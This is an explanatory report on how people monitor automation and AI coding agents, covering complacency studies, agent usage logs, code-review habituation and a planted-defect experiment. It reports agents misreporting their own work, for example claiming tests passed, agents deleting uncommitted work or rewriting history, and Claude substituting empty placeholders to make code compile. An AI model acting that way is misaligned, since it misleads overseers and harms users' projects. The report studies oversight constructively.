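In another experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993, participants only had to monitor the automation. They detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see when people were looking for them, and people missed them when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel pumps.

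A person and a machine can do worse together when the automation is better. The variable system caught 72% of malfunctions on average. If a participant caught 80% of the malfunctions it missed, the two together would catch 94%. The steady system caught 87.5%, so a participant using it would have to catch 55% of the malfunctions it missed to match that total.

### Why steady reliability led to worse monitoring

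The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter afterwards strengthens that view. Someone whose automation behaves the same way for half an hour decides early on how much attention it needs and has no reason to reconsider, while someone whose automation becomes much worse in alternate ten-minute periods has to keep reconsidering.

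The number of failures can't explain the difference. People with the constant, low-reliability system had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, compared with an average of 4.5 in the variable group, but they caught a smaller share than that group did. They also did no better than people with the constant 87.5% system, which surprised the researchers. People would seem to have little reason to trust a system that misses nearly half of all malfunctions. But each of these subgroups probably had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

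Langer's explanation is also only an inference, because the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes no measure of what participants believed about the automation. A simpler possibility is that ten minutes of poor automation performance reminds people to check the gauges, and they keep checking into the next period of good performance.

### What later research added

In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley described complacency as part of a wider problem that included both "misuse", or over-reliance on automation, and "disuse", or neglect of automation that would help. False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a warning system for an agent detects 95% of failed tasks and also goes off on 5% of successful ones. If one task in 1,000 fails, about 98% of the warnings will be false. A user who starts to ignore them may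 go from disuse of the alarm to misuse of the agent, relying on it with no effective warning of failure.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two further studies with simulated flight tasks. Monitoring became worse as the system became more reliable and as people gained experience with it. The earlier experiment had found no effect of reliability level, but both systems it compared failed often.

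Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They treated it as closely related to automation bias, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

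This result suggests that telling users to be careful may not make delegation safer. The participants in the simulator had been told that the automation would fail and that they were responsible for catching its failures.

### When missing a failure is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks sometimes has to look away from each one. If they checked the automation as often as its failure rate justified, and it failed while they were looking elsewhere, they made no mistake. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the use of the word in accident investigations, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

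A simple calculation shows how much this matters when failures are rare. Suppose that each look at an agent costs c, that it fails λ times per hour on average, and that a failure costs h for every hour until the user notices it. A user who looks every T hours will notice a failure T/2 hours late on average, so monitoring and failures together cost

c/T + λhT/2

per hour. This is lowest when

T = √(2c / λh)

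If a look costs 50 cents of the user's time and an unnoticed failure costs $100 an hour, the best intervals are as follows.

| Average time between failures | Best interval between looks | Failures noticed within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 19 minutes | 53% |
| 1,000 hours | 3.2 hours | 5% |
| 100,000 hours | 32 hours | 0.5% |

When an agent's failures become 100 times rarer, the user should check on it only a tenth as often. If an agent fails once in 1,000 hours, 95% of its failures will go unnoticed for more than ten minutes. An investigator might well call the user complacent, but checking more often would take more effort than it was worth.

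If a failure does all its damage at once, the user has to decide whether to check each piece of work before it takes effect. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of failures, and each uncaught failure costs $1,000. Checking then pays only if more than one task in 160 fails. If one task in 1,000 fails, checking all 1,000 tasks would cost $5,000 and prevent $800 of losses on average, so it is better to check none of them. If each failure costs $50,000 instead, the same checks would prevent $40,000 of losses on average. A user who underestimates the possible loss will therefore check too little.

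*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation. In its model, the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, presumably because the gauges went wrong equally often. Data from an earlier experiment showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the best strategy. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

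Even so, the objection doesn't fully explain the 1993 result. The variable group caught many more failures without doing noticeably worse at the other tasks, so the constant group could apparently have looked at the gauges more often with little harm to their other tasks. Failures also weren't rare for people with the low-reliability system, who had one to catch every 86 seconds on average. The constant group probably did check too little, but it's unclear by how much, because the researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the other tasks and counted how many failures people caught, not how often they looked.

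Researchers who study complacency among users of agents face the same difficulty. Besides counting missed failures, they need to record how often people checked and estimate how often checking would have been worthwhile.

### From cockpits to AI agents

The conditions that produced poor monitoring in the simulator are common among users of agents. Many people do other work while an agent runs, as developers did in METR's second productivity trial, and failures become rarer as agents improve. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that watching an automated system for rare failures is perhaps the worst job for human attention, and that people are likely to disengage further as AI becomes more reliable. They cite a review in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear and other monitoring work.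 They acknowledge that laboratory findings don't always hold in real workplaces, where experienced operators can sometimes compensate. Their evidence comes mostly from people such as lifeguards and radiologists, so their claims about supervising AI are largely predictions.

Working with an agent also differs from the simulator task in important ways. In the simulator, the gauges were always in view and each fault disappeared after ten seconds. Someone who gives an agent an afternoon's work may not look at it again until it has finished. One advantage is that a finished document doesn't disappear, so a busy user can check it the next morning. But by then the agent may have built hours of work on an early mistake, or done something irreversible, as the agent at PocketOS did.

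The vigilance decrement applies most directly to people who watch an agent's action log as it scrolls past or approve its steps one at a time. In vigilance experiments, people detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if the signals are just as frequent. A dangerous step is therefore harder to notice when an agent takes hundreds of harmless steps before it. Repeated approval requests can also cause habituation, a separate problem.

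When the simulator's automation missed a fault, the green light stayed on. An agent's closing summary can give the same false reassurance, and it may be more persuasive than a light because it is fluent and includes reasons, even when it is wrong about what the agent did.

Participants in the simulator could see that a pointer was out of place just by looking at it, but some of an agent's failures aren't visible in this way. A wrong clause in a contract looks like any other clause to someone who doesn't know what the contract should say. The encouraging part of the 1993 result, that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do, may therefore not apply to agents. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can bring the process back under control. A coding agent that works around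 a broken component without fixing it can likewise leave the program running and the user unaware of the fault.

Variable reliability kept participants alert in the simulator, where they could see when the automation had failed. Uneven performance may not keep users of AI agents alert in the same way. If a user never discovers an agent's mistakes, an agent that is excellent at one task and poor at the next will look consistently excellent. Even a user who finds every mistake may not notice a change in reliability. If an update lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 85%, the user should expect 15 failures in the next 100 tasks instead of 10, but an agent still at 90% would produce 15 or more about 7% of the time.

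### Mental load among programmers who supervise agents

Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Vibe Paradox* that supervising an agent may be hard work, so boredom may not be the main worry. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to study 11 students with software development experience.

Each student worked for two 20-minute sessions, one with Cursor's agent, which edits files itself, and one with GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions and proposes changes that the programmer can apply. They worked on their own project in one session and an unfamiliar web application in the other. The researchers estimated mental load from the ratio of theta brain waves at the front of the head to alpha waves further back, which tends to rise when people have to hold more in mind.

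| Median load, as a multiple of the resting level | Copilot Chat | Cursor's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Unfamiliar code | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Load was higher with the agent on both kinds of project, especially while students wrote prompts and checked the running application. Their requests to the agent were also longer, and more often described the application's current behavior and set conditions for the result.

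The evidence on load is limited. Two of the EEG recordings failed, so the highest figure in the table comes from only three people. Each student used one tool on their own project and the other on the unfamiliar code, so each row compares different people. The researchers therefore described the brain measurements without testing them statistically. The study had no session without AI, so it can't show whether supervising an agent is harder than programming alone. Also, 20 minutes is too short to show how people supervise an agent over a working day.

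Schutz and colleagues also report that an EEG measure of motivation stayed close to neutral when students used the agent, even on their own projects. They call this "interest atrophy", a strong term for a result based on nine recordings. Students who had used the agent on unfamiliar code reported more trust in AI than the others, although their work was not significantly better. But the students rated their trust only once, after both sessions, and the comparison is between groups of six and five.

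The screen recordings provide better evidence, because they cover all 22 sessions and show a large, statistically significant change in how students checked the work. With Copilot Chat, students read code after 73% of their prompts on their own projects and 62% on the unfamiliar application. With the agent, these figures fell to 29% and 34%. Students looked at the running application after 83% of prompts with the agent, compared with 47% with Copilot Chat. With the agent, they most often went straight from the prompt to the application, without reading the code or the agent's account of its changes.

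The study did not count how many defects the students missed. Trying out an application is a sensible way to find a broken button, and it takes much less time than reading the code. But a programmer who only tries the application could easily miss a security flaw, however hard they concentrate.

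## Claude Code usage records and code reviews over time

An experiment lasting 20 minutes or two hours can't show how people supervise an agent after months of use. Researchers have instead studied companies' logs of their agents and the public history of code reviews on GitHub. As people gain experience, they approve more and comment less, but it is much harder to tell whether they also miss more mistakes.

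### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. It could examine these calls only one at a time, because it can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same job.

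To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and Anthropic's staff did not read it. In a check on internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved in an action, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The study's figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
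| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Tool calls with a person involved | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

Auto-approve lets the agent act without asking permission. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked before each action by default, so some of the rise in its use may come from people discovering the setting. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns, about one in 1,000, nearly doubled in length. These became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

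About 8,000 of the sampled actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread randomly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many jobs will include none and a few will include several.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic thinks experienced users change how they supervise. New users approved each action, so they rarely needed to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and stepped in when something went wrong. Anthropic argues that people don't have to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters, and it advises against rules requiring them to. People who must constantly approve actions also stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

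The interruption rate doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and two users each interrupt 9% of turns. The one who interrupts at random will catch 9% of the mistakes, while the one who interrupts only when something is wrong will catch 90%. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users already had all the help they needed. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone.

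The comparison by experience may also be comparing different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and it benefits if customers believe they can safely give agents more freedom. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, provides a partial check on Anthropic's findings. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The rate was stable over time, although the researchers tracked it by date and not by each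 user's experience.

The Stanford data give less support to Anthropic's finding that Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Claude asked in only about 3% of turns. But users objected to or corrected about 46% of its responses after it had finished, so interruptions are a small part of how they supervise it.

Supervision may still be weakening. Between February and the most recent months in the Stanford data, sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% of all sessions. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Users also kept 65% of what the agent wrote in those sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have been better targeted in these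 sessions, or users may have scrutinised it less.

### Mistakes that users notice

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of the Stanford data. Using an AI model, they found 16,118 cases in which a user objected because the agent had departed from what the user asked for or meant.

In 90.5% of these cases, the only consequence was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven cases, or about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewritten project history and deleted uncommitted work. These proportions are approximate, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

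When the logs showed how a problem was resolved, 91.5% of the fixes came after the user pushed back. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers' constant attention, which is unlikely to keep up as agents work alone for longer. Their conclusion is plausible, but the 91.5% figure is weak evidence for it. The researchers counted a case only if the user objected, so they missed most mistakes that an agent corrected before anyone complained, and the logs showed a resolution in only 9.3% of the cases they did count.

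Mistakes that nobody noticed are also missing, which makes the trend hard to interpret. The number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but this could be because agents improved or because users stopped looking closely. The same uncertainty affects the comparison between agents in code editors, which users tend to supervise closely, and command-line agents, which tend to get broader tasks. Users objected to command-line agents less than half as often per turn, but when those agents caused damage, it more often spread beyond the code to the wider project or outside systems.

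In 22.6% of cases, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test had passed. This share grew over the period, but the increase was not statistically significant within either type of tool. False reports are especially harmful because they make other failures harder to catch.

### The case for giving agents more freedom

People can also delegate too little. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeded 90% of the time, delegating a task was worth $60 and doing it by hand was worth $40, so a user who refused to delegate would give up $20 per task.

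Close supervision can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of tasks, an uncaught failure costs $1,000, and approving every action adds $20 of effort per task. Approving every action then saves money only if it raises the share of failures caught by more than 20 percentage points. If the agent failed at only 2% of tasks, catching every failure would save at most $20 per task on average, so approving every action would never save money.

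Anthropic believes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest Claude Code turns grew steadily across model releases, which suggests users were gradually making use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

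Turn length doesn't measure the quality of the work, so the result from Anthropic's staff is better evidence. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and employees of the company that makes an agent probably know its weaknesses better than most customers.

Anthropic contrasts the longest Claude Code turns, at about 42 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon, but warns that a horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. The five-hour figure also assumes that a 50% success rate is good enough. An unchecked task that risks $1,000 needs a 95.5% success rate, and at that rate the horizon falls to about 20 minutes under Ord's half-life model.

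The overhang is therefore most plausible for work that is easy to check or harmless if it fails. Much programming is like this, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort in fields like law, medicine or finance.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

After an agent finishes, a person reviews its code and decides whether to accept the pull request. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. The agents included GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. The researchers compared each person's early reviews with their later ones, using 11,429 reviews in total.

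| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. The rise in approvals is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when the first half of each person's reviews is compared with the second half. This comparison is a better guide to the typical reviewer, because a tenth of that person's 17 reviews is fewer than two. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

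Reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The researchers checked this by collecting reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, ten percentage points below the rate for agents.

### Habituation or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something the more it is repeated. Reviewers' comments fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. The researchers argue that if reviewers had only learned that agents were reliable, they would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely.

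The problem with this argument is that comments measure the faults a reviewer reports, not how carefully they read the code. Someone who reads every line of flawless code has nothing to report. If reviewers at first commented on 80% of the problems in each pull request, the same fall in comments could have happened because the code had fewer problems or because reviewers commented on a smaller share of them.

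| | Problems per pull request | Share reviewers comment on | Comments | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 1.26 | 80% | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Late reviews, if the code improved | 0.99 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Late reviews, if reviewers read less carefully | 1.26 | 63% | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Without a measure of the code's quality, nobody can tell whether the code improved, which would make users safer than before, or whether reviewers became careless and now miss almost twice as many problems. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

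The comparison with human-written code doesn't help here, because the agents may have improved while the people did not. All four main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues found that approval depended more on a reviewer's experience than on the date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in agents. But experience and date increase together for every reviewer, and the two are hard to separate with only about 17 reviews per reviewer. A team may also learn which tasks suit its agent and how to write instructions for it, so the code improves as the reviewer gains experience even if the model stays the same.

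*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) analysed the wording of 10,104 comments. As reviewers gained experience, their comments did not become significantly less varied, less technical or less constructive. This is weak evidence against carelessness, because someone who skims may still write a precise comment about the one problem they notice. The study used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews as the June paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the rise in approvals.

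Some reviewers say they have become more careful. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents said they had begun checking more deeply because AI-written code can look clean and still be wrong. These self-reports may be unreliable, since METR's first productivity trial found that developers could be badly mistaken about their own work with AI.

### A company that doubled its output

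Reviewers may also check less because they have more to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests.

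| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers also found that developers who had merged AI-written code were no more likely to open a bug fix next than a new feature. Both measures should have worsened if reviewers had started letting through a lot of obviously broken code. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they fit the view that agents earned some of the trust they received.

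The figures on reversed changes don't show that the remaining checks were adequate. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices a fault, so a hidden security flaw would not appear in the figures. The researchers say their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

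The company's number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments each month and approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. This looks more like reviewers spreading the same amount of attention over more work than losing interest. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Still, the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% as the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

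The fall in human review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People usually reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

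### Data that would settle the question

Researchers need to know how many faults were in the code as well as how many the reviewers found. One source is the later history of merged pull requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human-written pull requests in the same projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to introduce a bug. The two studies used different methods, and neither followed reviewers as they gained experience.

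*Who Finishes the Job?* drew its pull requests from AIDev, the same collection that Yu and colleagues used, so researchers could link later fixes to each reviewer's experience. If fixes became more common as reviewers approved more, that would suggest habituation, while a decline would make justified trust more likely. This comparison would miss faults that nobody discovered, but independent experts could look for them in a random sample of approved code without knowing who had reviewed it or when.

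A stronger test would use planted faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) planted them in code written by people, labelled parts of the code as AI-generated for only some reviewers, and tracked the reviewers' eye movements. As the title indicates, the label did not reduce scrutiny. But a single session can't show whether scrutiny changes after months of reviewing agents' work.

A company could run such a test over a longer period, with its reviewers' consent, by occasionally planting a known fault in an agent's pull request and removing it before release. If reviewers were habituating, they would catch fewer planted faults of equal difficulty as they gained experience. If their detection rate held steady while experts found fewer natural faults in the agent's code, the growing trust would be justified. The company would need to plant a little over 100 faults at the start and as many again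 later to have the standard 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 80% to 63%, as in the earlier example. With 400 reviewers, each would see less than one planted fault per period on average.

The same approach would work for Claude Code. Experts could review a random sample of sessions from new and experienced users, without knowing which were which, and mark the moments when the user should have stepped in. The share of those moments when the user did step in would be a direct estimate of d.

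## A coding experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code so that they could count the ones participants missed. Records of ordinary code reviews don't allow this, because nobody knows how many faults there were. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, which are errors that no failed test or error message reveals. When they missed one, they were usually confident that the code was right.

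### The experiment

The researchers analysed the work of 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic Python programming skills. Each person did six short tasks, such as merging class timetables or totalling members' charges. For each task, they read a list of requirements and asked a coding agent to write a function. They could then read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

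The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, and in the last two it failed the checks, with a comment explaining what was wrong.

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The planted defect made it ignore refunds too. A member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund should have had a total of zero, but the function returned $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Participants had to think to test a refund or notice the missing subtraction in the code.

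### What participants missed

| What happened to the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant fixed it | 28 |
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Participant added only general checks | 23 |
| Participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Participant saw evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

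Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains little of this. But their extra checks were often too general to help. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work, which was unlikely to reveal a mistake about refunds.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%). They were barely more confident when they had fixed it. How thoroughly they thought they had checked, compared with their own usual standard, was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.9 points higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded.

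Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have led participants to fix the remaining defects.

People with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Those who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use apparently does not teach people to find agents' mistakes.

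Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects. At that rate, delegating would be a mistake in the earlier example. A user who caught 39% of failures would gain $19 per task, compared with $60 for a user who caught 80% and $40 for doing the task by hand.

### Did a visible failure make people more careful?

When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correctly completed task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert, but a single success undoes the effect.

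The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, so one or two unusual participants could have produced much of the difference. The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.046) and remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. The size of the drop is also hard to explain. If a failure made people more alert only temporarily, detection should have returned to its usual level of about 39%, not fallen to 9%.

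Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a round's visible failure than on those that came before it (40% and 39%). This comparison is also imperfect, because everyone had already seen a failure by the second round.

Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions were wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may have come from practice at the tasks. People also seldom get such feedback at work.

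### What the laboratory can show

The experiment shows that people can check an agent's work, feel sure of it and still miss a defect that violates the requirements in front of them. The 39% figure is less general because it is an average across six defects that the researchers chose. Detection ranged from one participant in 12, for a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, to nine in 12 for the billing error.

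People at work might do better or worse than the participants did. They might try harder, since one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". But the agent's first version was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than most users would tolerate. People tend to miss more problems when problems are rare, so they might overlook a larger share of defects from an agent that usually succeeds. Real projects are also much larger than a single function.

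The figure also applies only to failures that the checks don't reveal. This limit matters more as agents get better at running tests and fixing the failures those tests reveal. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of tasks, the checks reveal half of those failures, and the user catches all of the revealed failures and 39% of the hidden ones. About 6% of all tasks then end in an uncaught failure. If a new version fixes all the revealed failures before handing over the work, its success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but uncaught failures stay at about 6% of tasks. The share of failures the user catches falls from about 70% to 39%, even though the user is as careful as before.

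### Knowing the subject or knowing how to program

Participants in the experiment received complete written requirements. In ordinary use, people have to decide what they want, which seems to depend more on knowing the subject than on knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

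Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. An accountant who had never used Python could therefore count as an expert by specifying the right reconciliation rules and catching a case the program mishandled.

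Claude also judged whether the user had achieved their aim. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or explicit confirmation from the user.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
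| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and users in the same broad type of occupation. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough.

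Being a programmer made less difference. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else. This is compatible with programming skill helping in the laboratory, because participants there all had the same requirements and differed mainly in their ability to test and read code. In ordinary work, even a good programmer who doesn't know that refunds reduce a balance won't test for it.

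However, the measures of expertise and verified success overlap, because asking Claude to run tests can raise a user's expertise rating, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. Part of the gap in verified success may therefore reflect a habit of asking for evidence. The much smaller relative gap in partial success fits this explanation. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

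Verified success also doesn't mean the work was correct. The faulty billing function passed its checks, and a confident user would have saved it. A Claude Code session that ended that way could easily count as a verified success. Anthropic could not see whether people later used the code or threw it away.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

A user who can fully check the work for much less effort than doing it has little to fear from an unreliable agent. Let T be the time the task takes by hand and C the time needed to instruct the agent and check its work. If the check catches every failure and the user then does the failed tasks by hand, delegating takes C + (1 − p)T on average. It saves time when

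C < pT

Delegating a one-hour task saves time only if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than 54 minutes when it succeeds 90% of the time, or less than 30 minutes when it succeeds half the time. If the check misses failures, instructing and checking must take even less time to make up for the damage.

How much work it takes to check an agent's output depends on what the user has to confirm. Suppose an agent searches 500 contracts for any that lack a certain clause and names three. The user can check those three by reading them, but has to search the other 497 to confirm that the agent didn't miss any. Similarly, a user can check each statement in a summary against the original, but has to read the whole original to find out what the agent left out.

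Checking also takes a lot of effort when the user doesn't understand the work. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study understood the expected output but "not all of the implementation", and so accepted the code and ran the test cases. Another accepted code because reproducing the work would have taken too long. An agent lets people produce things they could not have made themselves, and these are often the things they are least able to check. One possible shortcut is to read the agent's record of its steps, and other shortcuts involve no reading at all.

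### Tests: moving Bun to a new language

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect. In May 2026, the engineer who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, relied mainly on tests to accept about a million lines of code from agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

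Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time for 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. At least two other copies checked each piece of work for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. Sumner read much of the code but could not read all of it. Bun's existing tests made more than a million comparisons on each of the three platforms for which he gives figures. He merged the new version only after every test had passed and he had confirmed that none had been skipped.

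The tests worked well because they already existed and because, being written in TypeScript, they applied equally to the old and new versions. Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside an installed copy of Claude Code, so it evidently works well enough for a widely used product.

Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since fixed. In one, the translation had put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the step ran in the developers' debug version but not in the one users received. Another fault cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded.

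Agents can also meet a target in a way the user didn't want. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, or translate into a runnable program, Claude put empty placeholders in place of the functions that caused errors. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. Without tests of what those functions did, the compiling code would have looked like progress.

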